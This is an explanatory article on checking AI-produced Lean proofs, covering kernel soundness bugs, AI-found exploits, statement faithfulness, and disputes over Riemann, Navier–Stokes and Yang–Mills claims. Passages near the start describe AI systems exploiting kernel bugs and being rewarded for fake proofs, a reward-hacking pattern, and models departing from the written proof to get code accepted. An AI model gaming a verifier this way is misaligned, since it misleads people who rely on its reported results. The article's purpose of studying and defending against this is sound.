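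A week earlier, the developers had fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, an attack using it had to run in the same process as the kernel, so checking an exported file with comparator was safe. The notes also describe a further bug that let a bogus proof through the kernel. nanoda accepted that proof too, although the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. Running all three checkers is therefore better than running any two.

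By contrast, according to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its entire release history. Lean 4 may have more bugs, but people now also have AI models that are good at finding them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases like Kumar's. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he said in a comment quoted on Openwall.

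*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic responding to the Collatz case, notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which Paulson created.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

Months before the Collatz case, some critics doubted that proof assistants were robust against AI. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 essay first titled "Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs", broadly agrees that formal verification is a good use of AI but disputes that formal work is automatically free of slop.

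A more serious objection to machine checking is that Lean's users have mostly been honest people who wanted to know whether they had made a mistake, while an AI system may be rewarded whenever Lean's kernel accepts its proof. Exploiting a bug in the kernel then earns the same reward as finding a real proof. AlphaEvolve found flaws in its evaluators in much this way, without any intention to deceive.

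The essay also argues that proofs are harder to repair than ordinary programs. A programmer who finds a bug can often change what the program is supposed to do, for example by having it return an empty list instead of crashing, but someone proving a theorem can't change the theorem. A gap in a proof is therefore harder to fix and more likely to mean that the theorem is false. The essay illustrates this with a chart that it says is made up and reflects experts' lore, not data. If the argument is right, a formal proof that is 95 per cent complete may be worth very little. The argument doesn't count against a finished proof that passes a full audit.

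The same caution applies to software that comes with a proof. *Who watches the watchers* describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The agents' proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the code that runs compiled programs, and testing the program revealed a bug there.

There are good defences against such attacks. Checking an inert export removes the easiest ones. An attacker who faces several checkers has to fool all of them with the same file, and the Collatz exploit needed two separate bugs to fool two. One can also prove that a checker is correct. Kumar helped to write one such checker, Candle, and published his "disproof" partly to publicise a company that uses it.

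That detail comes from *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which also points out that anyone who reviewed Kumar's code, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. The essay describes a bet on whether a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems within a year. Its author thinks one will, and the other party disagrees. The outcome depends largely on the proof's length. Reviewers can spot a strange definition in a short file, but nobody can read millions of lines, so for a very long proof they have to rely on programs to find anything odd.

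### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the largest test of these methods so far. In the note announcing it, he says that he and Claude formalised the argument "without assumptions". An audit can check that claim without relying on his word or on anyone's understanding of the mathematics.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes an audit he ran at the University of Waterloo. He used Claude Code, made by the same company as the model that found the proof, but he published the scripts so that others could repeat the work. Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of further checks at MIT. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) summarise the log as it stood on 22 November.

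| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does it compile? | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Does it assume anything extra? | The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms |
| Does the exported file match the source? | A machine with no network connection rebuilt it exactly, all 61.5 billion bytes |
| Do independent checkers agree? | nanoda and con-leche accepted the full export, and lean4lean accepted every file |

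The joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), also lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export by 21 November. According to Sutherland's log, that run was still in progress a day later, though the official kernel had already accepted each file separately. The discrepancy hardly matters, because other checkers had finished checking the export.

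Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address the worry that the Collatz case raised. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. This guarantee also covers flaws in Lean's logic, which every faithful copy of the kernel would share. It doesn't cover the computer that runs the checker, but a hardware fault is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer on many machines.

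Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. This is nearly right, but the statement being proved must also be correct. James Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain of the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

Alpöge expected other people to simplify the argument quickly, and they did. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. Root.cz reports that it also passed independent checks. At 500 lines a day, one person would need more than 90 years to read the original but only about five months to read the short version, so any trick that depended on length would be much harder to hide.

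Explanations for human readers are not as far along. Rubinstein's guide, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it can't yet replace the Lean code. Two other reconstructions are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long. AI systems wrote much of both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full by 1 December. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, released a six-page note on the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

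The Lean community has certified the proof, and at the start of December Root.cz knew of no documented error that would undermine it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" (IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026)).

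### A proof with a part missing

On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge also released a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, written with Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed in finite time with no outside force. This is the unforced problem, which OpenAI's September result did not address. The paper comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

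The claim is much further from being settled. Hindustan Times reported in late November that, according to the project's own repository, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the authors had not yet released. Liu, writing the same month, knew of no independent check.

A *numerical certificate* is a set of numbers that a reader can use to confirm that a calculation gives what the proof needs. For example, 1.4142 and 1.4143 are enough to show that *x*² = 2 has a solution between them, because their squares are 1.99996164 and 2.00024449, one below 2 and one above. A certificate for a fluid flow could contain an enormous number of such comparisons, and no one can check them without the numbers.

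An auditor can still compile the Lean library and look for where it assumes the missing calculation, which might be in an extra axiom, a "sorry", or a condition in the main theorem. If the rest of the code passes, the audit will have shown that the fluid blows up provided the calculation is right. Outsiders can't check the calculation until the certificate is released.

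## Checking that the formal proof matches the announced claim

A Lean proof that passes every audit establishes only its own formal statement. A *formalisation* is a statement or proof rewritten in a language such as Lean, and it is *faithful* if it has the same meaning as the original text. Lean can't check faithfulness because it never receives the original, so someone has to compare the two.

An announcement usually includes a written proof as well as a claim, so there are two things to check: whether the formal statement matches the announced claim, and whether the formal proof follows the written one. A formalisation can pass either check and fail the other.

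### What each comparison is for

Anthropic's recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, mention. The theorem itself fits in three:

```
theorem fermat (n x y z : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true can compare these lines with the theorem and rely on Lean to check the other 13 million.

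Suppose someone formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem but forgets to require that *x* is positive. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no sound checker will accept a proof of it. If they instead require *n* to be a multiple of 4, the statement is true, and Fermat himself had an argument that proves it. Lean would accept that easy proof, even though the theorem is much weaker. Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to block the proof, so when a proof already exists, the main thing to check is whether the formal statement is weaker than the announced claim.

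| Purpose | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether the announced theorem is true | The formal statement with the announcement |
| Deciding whether it earns a prize | The formal statement with the wording of the prize problem |
| Using a lemma from the written paper | The formal version of that lemma with the written version |
| Learning or extending the method | The formal proof with the written proof, step by step |

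### A correct proof that hides a mistake

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of a formal proof that hides an error in a written one. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. The factorization is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is below 1.

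The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is *x* + 1 when *x* is at least −1, so the theorem is true.

The researchers gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to write the argument as Lean code that compiles. It returned a correct proof, based on the correct factorisation. Such a proof might look like this:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
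    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The tactic `ring` checks an identity by multiplying it out, so Lean would reject the file if the third line contained the wrong factorisation from the written proof. A model therefore has to depart from the written proof to produce code that compiles. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the written version was right.

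Models usually formalise a proof by writing code, running Lean, and revising the code until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop compares the code with the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can finish only by finding another proof.

A formal proof can also replace a correct written argument with a different one. One theorem is that when a symmetric matrix is multiplied by itself, the diagonal entries of the result never add up to less than zero. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), they add up to 10. The written proof changes coordinates so that only two numbers remain, 3 and −1, and adds their squares, 9 + 1. ChatGPT's Lean version skips the change of coordinates and adds the squares of the original entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1. Both arguments work, but Lean has not checked the change of coordinates.

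### The Navier–Stokes announcement

Both questions apply on a much larger scale to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a fluid that starts at rest while a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without bound in finite time, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running an internal model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

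In the official description of the prize problem, Charles Fefferman of Princeton University lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |
| D | Repeating | Smooth force allowed | Some flow breaks down |

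OpenAI says its proof establishes both C and D. Liu treats the prize question as the unforced problem, which is narrower than the official wording. But Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, note that most people mean the unforced versions when they say "the Navier–Stokes problem". The result does not answer those, since A and C could both be true. They also report that on 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem "has apparently been settled" but left its formal evaluation for later. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

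The prize problem requires a smooth, or well-behaved, force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that a version of the related Euler equations breaks down under a messy force. If a formal statement left out the smoothness condition, Lean could accept a valid proof of a theorem that falls short of the prize. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in September that independent review was incomplete, and that part of it was to check that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

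### Four derivatives in the paper, five in Lean

Bastounis and colleagues instead examined the proof itself. One of its lemmas takes a smooth function *F* on a repeating square and gives a second function whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. The written paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of this second function using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses *m* + 5.

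Both proofs split *F* into waves. If *F* has *r* bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* has strength at most about 1/*k*^*r*. Solving the equation can multiply that strength by about *k*, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by *k*^*m*. With *r* = *m* + 4, each wave therefore contributes at most about 1/*k*³. In two dimensions, roughly *k* waves have frequency close to *k*, so together they contribute at most about 1/*k*², and the sum over all frequencies is finite. With *r* = *m* + 5, each wave contributes at most about 1/*k*⁴, which is smaller than necessary for a finite sum.

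The paper's figure therefore looks reasonable, but Lean has checked only the weaker lemma. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because the Lean proof derives it from its own lemmas. But if a later step in the written proof needs the stronger bound, that step relies on something Lean hasn't checked.

The other mismatch is in an estimate about pressure, part of an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on how large the difference between the two velocities is near a given place. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies, and the inequalities in the paper don't turn one bound into the other. The paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the operator and needs an extra derivative as a result. Perhaps the model used the easier fact because it had to prove everything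 it relied on, whereas the paper could cite a theorem.

GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in just over three minutes, and the researchers then worked through the details themselves. Their prompts named the passage and said they were concerned that it had not been translated faithfully. These prompts were leading, so the two successes don't show how often the model would wrongly report a mismatch in a faithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues also think that OpenAI's companion proof for the Euler equations is very likely to contain substantial mismatches, but they have made only a preliminary examination of it.

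They do not claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that the problem is unlikely to be fatal, since Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, though not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is quite plausible, and it fits the code repository's description, which mentions formalisations of "the results", not of the written proofs. But it means Lean has checked one proof and left parts of the other unchecked. Mathematicians who want to learn the method will read the 166-page paper, so it still needs ordinary refereeing.

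### Why faithful translation is harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general theorem. In their summary, faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops. Their example is a textbook that defines a number without showing that it exists.

The author chooses a polynomial equation with several unknowns, including *n*, and defines *N* as the smallest whole number *n* for which the equation has no solution in whole numbers. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If *N* exists, the remark is trivial. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no *N*, so *r* is undefined and the remark doesn't refer to any number. In that case, a faithful translator should decline to translate it.

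Suppose we had a magic box that could determine whether any ordinary program stops. For a particular *n*, we could write a program that searches for a solution and stops if it finds one, then use the box to find out whether a solution exists. We could do this for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on until we reached a value with no solution. But if every *n* has a solution, we would never finish, and we couldn't use the box to find this out in advance, because it works only on ordinary programs and our procedure uses the box. The researchers prove that, with at least nine unknowns besides *n*, no method can settle every case even with the box. For more elaborate definitions, even stronger boxes are not enough.

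Lean does not always reject a text of this kind. For example, the equation *x* + *y* = *n* has a solution for every *n* (*x* = *n* and *y* = 0), so *N* does not exist. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

The theorem is correct but has little bearing on actual papers. It rules out only a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every possible text. A translator could still sometimes answer "I don't know", or ask the author to prove that *N* exists, which careful authors do anyway. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular text is hard to translate, just as the halting problem doesn't stop programmers from proving that particular programs stop. The mistake in the example with *x* + *y* = *n* is easy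 to see.

The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. GPT-6 Astra and the researchers found them by comparing the paper's estimates with those in the code. The loop that stops as soon as Lean accepts the code is enough to explain them.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The best counts of mistakes in formal statements come from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. The team wrote its 50 Lean statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each in depth for missing conditions and wrong edge cases. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in eleven of them. The team corrected these before releasing the dataset, and nobody has reported another mistake since.

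Eleven in 50 is 22 per cent, but with so small a sample the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 35 per cent. It may well be higher for harder subjects. The team graded 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean, and 36 of the 50 came from the easiest of five grades, with none from the hardest two. The 22 per cent applies to statements before the AI audits, so it isn't the error rate of the published dataset.

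A larger collection, Formal Conjectures, consists mainly of open problems. By 2 October 2026 it had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of wrong formalisations. This ratio of about 14 corrections per 100 statements isn't an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and others may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

The seven Annals theorems that lacked an assumption as published would be false if translated word for word. One theorem, about random polynomials, is false for degree 2, which the paper doesn't exclude. Another, about sets with a certain additive structure, needs the set to be nonempty. The team added the missing assumptions, and asked the authors when their intention was unclear. A formal statement can therefore differ from the published text without being wrong, but someone should be able to explain the difference.

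The team found that authors sometimes rely on unstated conventions that specialists know. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation may have ordinary derivatives, or it may satisfy the equation only in a weaker, averaged sense. Lean requires the translator to choose one meaning, and the two choices can give different theorems.

Translations can be much worse when people don't review them carefully. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues report that other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. They quote a member of the Lean community who examined one book, where the project claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another member looked at the algebraic geometry and found that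 the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These comments are about individual books, not an audit of all 26, but they show that the number of declarations that compile can be a poor measure of how much has been correctly formalised.

### The Yang–Mills claim

The dispute over the Yang–Mills problem is about the statement itself. Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. The prize problem has two parts. The first is to prove that the theory exists, by constructing it rigorously in four dimensions. The second is to prove that it has a *mass gap*, which roughly means that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. It also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and of "a unified completion of the Standard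 Model of particle physics".

At first, outsiders had no proof to compare with the announcement. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published its other new results at once but left the release of the physics material to a five-member committee of outside experts, led by David Gross. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. The committee said that before releasing the 1,147-page proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

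Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected that nobody could tell what OpenAI meant by "existence". His post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company as saying it finished the Lean formalisation on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. It also reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing its results had called for the details to be released immediately.

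On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members had checked that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, and that they published the roughly one million lines of code. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. The committee compared the statements and left Lean to check the steps, which is a reasonable way to establish that a theorem is true. But the result then depends on exactly which statement the committee compared with the formalisation.

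Woit argues that the statement proved was not the one in the prize problem. Physicists approximate space-time by a grid of points, and the theory is supposed to be the limit as the spacing shrinks to zero. A "weak existence" proof shows only that these approximations converge for some sequence of ever finer grids. Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem, which uses that term, excludes such a proof unless it also establishes properties of the theory, such as a mass gap and the standard axioms.

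The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on shows why that is not much. Because all its terms lie between −1 and 1, some infinite selection of them must approach a limit. But the odd-numbered terms have the limit 1 and the even-numbered terms have the limit −1, so knowing that a limit exists doesn't tell us what it is, or whether another selection would give the same one. Similarly, different sequences of grids might lead to different theories, or to one without the properties that physicists need.

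Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of this weak kind and establishes neither a mass gap nor anything comparable, so he considers the claim to have solved half the prize problem untrue. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Both could be right, because a proof can be correct and an important advance without meeting the conditions of the prize. A specialist should be able to settle much of the disagreement without understanding the proof, by comparing the properties listed in the formal statement, which Lean has checked, with Jaffe and Witten's conditions.

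About a month after the announcement, and after much criticism, the committee released the manuscript too. It defended the delay by saying it felt responsible for checking such an important claim before distributing it. The manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics and the proposed completion of the Standard Model, but Woit considers the committee's assessments of these parts highly incomplete. He points out that the proposed completion has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. If so, the theorem may be valid but OpenAI gave it the wrong name, an error Lean can't detect.

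### Comparing a formal statement with its text

This comparison usually requires knowledge of the subject and the ability to read Lean. These steps go roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. Write the claim as one complete sentence before opening the code. For statement C of the Navier–Stokes problem, it might be: "There are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force in infinite space for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time." Reading the code first makes it easy to overlook a condition that the code leaves out.

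2. Look for a formal statement that someone else wrote. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the Lean community could use the version already in Mathlib. Rute describes a proposal to give every open problem its own standalone file, so that anyone could paste in a claimed solution and see whether its author had changed the theorem or added axioms. He sympathises with the idea, though he thinks it may suit only some cases.

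3. Follow every definition down to Mathlib. A definition called `SmoothForce` could require infinitely many derivatives or only one, and Lean pays no attention to the name. The Annals team used Mathlib's definitions wherever it could, because the community had already reviewed them.

4. Check the order of "for every" and "there is". For every whole number there is a larger one, but there is no whole number larger than every other. In an estimate, a constant that works for all cases is much more useful than a separate constant for each case.

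5. Try the edge cases, as with any theorem, and look especially for places where Lean supplies a default value. In Mathlib, 1/0 equals 0, so a formula may still have a value where the written text would be meaningless.

6. Find an example that satisfies all the conditions, which rules out contradictory ones. Then look for a suspiciously short proof. The Annals team told its AI auditors to try this, because an easy proof or disproof of a famous theorem almost certainly means that the formal statement is wrong.

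7. Ask a reader who hasn't seen the announcement to put the formal statement into words, and compare the answer with the sentence from step 1. If the reader is a model, use a different one from the model that wrote the code. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a translation back into words can contain errors of its own, so any difference should send the checker back to the code.

8. If the written proof matters too, match its lemmas with the Lean code one at a time. Compare every constant, exponent and number of derivatives, and mark each lemma as the same, different or missing. Lean's approval does not extend to the lemmas that are different or missing, so a referee has to check those in the ordinary way.

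## Checking that the result is new

Even if a formal proof is valid and matches the announced claim, someone may have proved the same theorem decades ago. A checker can judge whether a proof is correct from the proof alone, but whether the result is new depends on everything other people have done, including unpublished work. No document can prove that a result is new, though a single earlier paper can disprove it. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that "new" can only mean that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach at the time.

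It also helps to ask which part of a result is supposed to be new. One of the AI results Liu lists is a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture by another method, so at most the argument is new. An announcement that a system has "solved an open problem" implies that nobody had proved the theorem before.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

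In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another eleven. According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, called it "a dramatic misinterpretation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted their mistake.

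"Found solutions" can mean working out solutions or looking them up. The word "open" was also misleading, because on Bloom's site it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and one person can't follow the literature on all of them. Thousands of people would have noticed if somebody had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in 1985, but the answer to a minor Erdős question could easily go unnoticed in a paper about something else. The label "open" is therefore much stronger evidence that a problem is unsolved when the problem is famous.

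The search was still useful because it let Bloom correct his list and could save others from working on problems that were already solved. Terence Tao saw this kind of literature search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics at the time. It is especially helpful when the relevant papers are scattered or use different terms for the same thing. The results are also easy to check, since anyone can open the paper and compare its theorem with the problem.

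Erdős problem 397 is a case where the earlier solution was not in a research paper. The problem is about the numbers C(2*n*, *n*), which count the ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. It asks whether two products of such numbers, with no number used twice, can be equal in only finitely many ways. The answer is no. One example is

C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50)

We can check this without multiplying out the largest numbers. C(100, 50) is 99/25 times C(98, 49), and 6 × 924 = 5,544 is 99/25 times 20 × 70 = 1,400, so the two sides are equal. For any whole number *a* of at least 2, let *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1. Taking *n* to be *a*, 2*a* + 2 and *c* on the left, and *a* + 1, 2*a* and *c* + 1 on the right, gives an example.

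In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for an Erdős problem, and Aristotle formalised it in Lean. The problem turned out to have appeared as Problem 3 on the first day of the 2012 Chinese team selection test. Exam papers don't have abstracts or reference lists, so someone who searched only for papers citing Erdős would probably have missed it. Searching for the formula in a collection that included competition problems would have been more likely to find it.

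### Copying, recombination, rediscovery and new ideas

Finding an earlier solution doesn't show how the system reached its own. GPT-5.2 Pro may have seen an answer to the Chinese exam question during training or worked one out itself.

| Origin | What happened | What outsiders can see | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The system had seen the result and reproduced it | Shared wording, notation or mistakes, unless the system rewrote the text | Training data, prompts, search logs |
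| Recombination | The system joined known methods in a way nobody had before | Each step has a known source, but the combination has none | The sources it opened, and its failed attempts |
| Independent rediscovery | The system reached a known result without having seen it | The same as for a thoroughly rewritten copy | Evidence that the earlier work was out of its reach |
| New idea | A central step has no precedent | Specialists look for a precedent and find none | The same, plus any unpublished work it was shown |

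Outsiders can often recognise recombination by tracing each step to a source, but they usually need the developer's records to tell a rewritten copy from an independent rediscovery. Gusev and Bernal Neira explain why technical fixes don't help much. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's choice of words, so it disappears when someone rewords the text, and a theorem has no fixed wording to mark.

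Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct mathematics, because two people who do the same calculation correctly will get the same answer. If an old paper and a new one share the same unnecessary factor of 7, coincidence is unlikely.

*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* objects that a passage in an OpenAI document resembles part of a decade-old paper but doesn't cite it. The paper is about Cohn–Elkies functions, which mathematicians use to prove upper limits on how densely spheres can be packed. The complaint argues that the model must have trained on the paper, since nothing else would explain the similarity, but the model could also have rederived a standard argument. The missing citation is easier to establish than the copying, and it is a fault either way, because the literature on these functions is small enough to search.

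Erdős problem 1196, which an amateur, Liam Price, solved with ChatGPT in spring 2026, is at the other extreme. It concerns *primitive sets*, sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that people who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT kept the problem's original terms, yet its proof implicitly connected numbers with probability. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared this approach to a chess opening that people had overlooked out of habit.

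The specialists' surprise is good evidence that the approach was new to them, and they are the people most likely to know of a precedent. It is weaker evidence about other fields, where somebody may have used the same step for another purpose. Castelvecchi also notes that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. Most human papers do the same, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the systems' results.

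A test can rule out some copying in advance. The First Proof group chose lemmas whose proofs it had not published, so a system couldn't look them up. This works only if nobody else has published the same lemma and the group's proofs haven't reached the system another way.

### When ideas reach a system through its users

Mathematicians now discuss unfinished work with AI systems, and a company may later train a model on those conversations. The company may first *de-identify* them, or remove details that identify the user. The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that this doesn't necessarily remove the ideas. If someone types "my trick is to apply the estimate twice", deleting their name leaves the trick in the text.

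The mathematician Andreas Thom has asked whether his private ChatGPT conversations contributed to an earlier OpenAI result. An OpenAI researcher told him "that did not happen", but Thom said this didn't answer whether the company had used the conversations in training. Liu reports that researchers similarly suggested that key ideas in the ten results OpenAI released in August 2026 may have come from their own unpublished work. Nobody has shown publicly that a particular conversation led to a particular proof.

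An idea may reach an AI company even if its author never uses the company's products. Tristan Buckmaster, who still uses some AI tools but doesn't enter ideas he considers original, thinks grant reviewers may summarise proposals with language models. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports this as his suggestion and gives no example of it happening.

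### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster's concern comes from experience. He and Levent Alpöge were working on the breakdown of fluid equations when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The dates below come from OpenAI, Quanta Magazine, and Gusev and Bernal Neira.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Up to August | Buckmaster and Alpöge work together for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex |
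| 22 August | They have a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets its agents to work |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge announce their results |
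| 8 September | OpenAI announces its proof |

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumours prompted its effort, and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. According to Quanta Magazine, both groups relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method combines infinitely many well-behaved flows, called layers, into one that breaks down. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. Both groups seem to have found the missing step, a way to keep the combined force smooth.

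The argument is over whether OpenAI received more than a rumour. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex, and that he asked OpenAI whether its model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. By his account, the company told him the model didn't look up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. In his statement he said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone. He later told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" had known more than they let on, adding that "they" could mean the agents.

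OpenAI denies using the pair's work. OpenAI said in its announcement that its researchers and agents hadn't seen any of the work before its public release and had accessed no specific user data. It also said that, "while unlikely", it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. A day later, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes both statements.

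Those two months include August, when the pair had their Euler proof, so the second denial covers some of the most important material. It doesn't cover the earlier part of their year of work, and, as quoted, it refers only to Buckmaster's prompts.

The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", and that Buckmaster disputes this. The answer may depend on which proof they mean. OpenAI's agents also solved an Euler problem, but one without an outside force, and the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said they used totally different means. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

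That similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both groups could have taken the general method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the published papers without seeing the private drafts. An unusual detail that appears in both the proof and the pair's August drafts, but not in the published work, would be stronger evidence.

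An independent examiner could look for such a detail if given access to the drafts and the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes. If the messages show that the agents tried several ways to smooth the force and failed before they found one that worked, that would support OpenAI's account. It wouldn't exclude help from training, because a model can use something it learned there without mentioning the source. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which could reveal hints from its staff but not what the model had learned beforehand.

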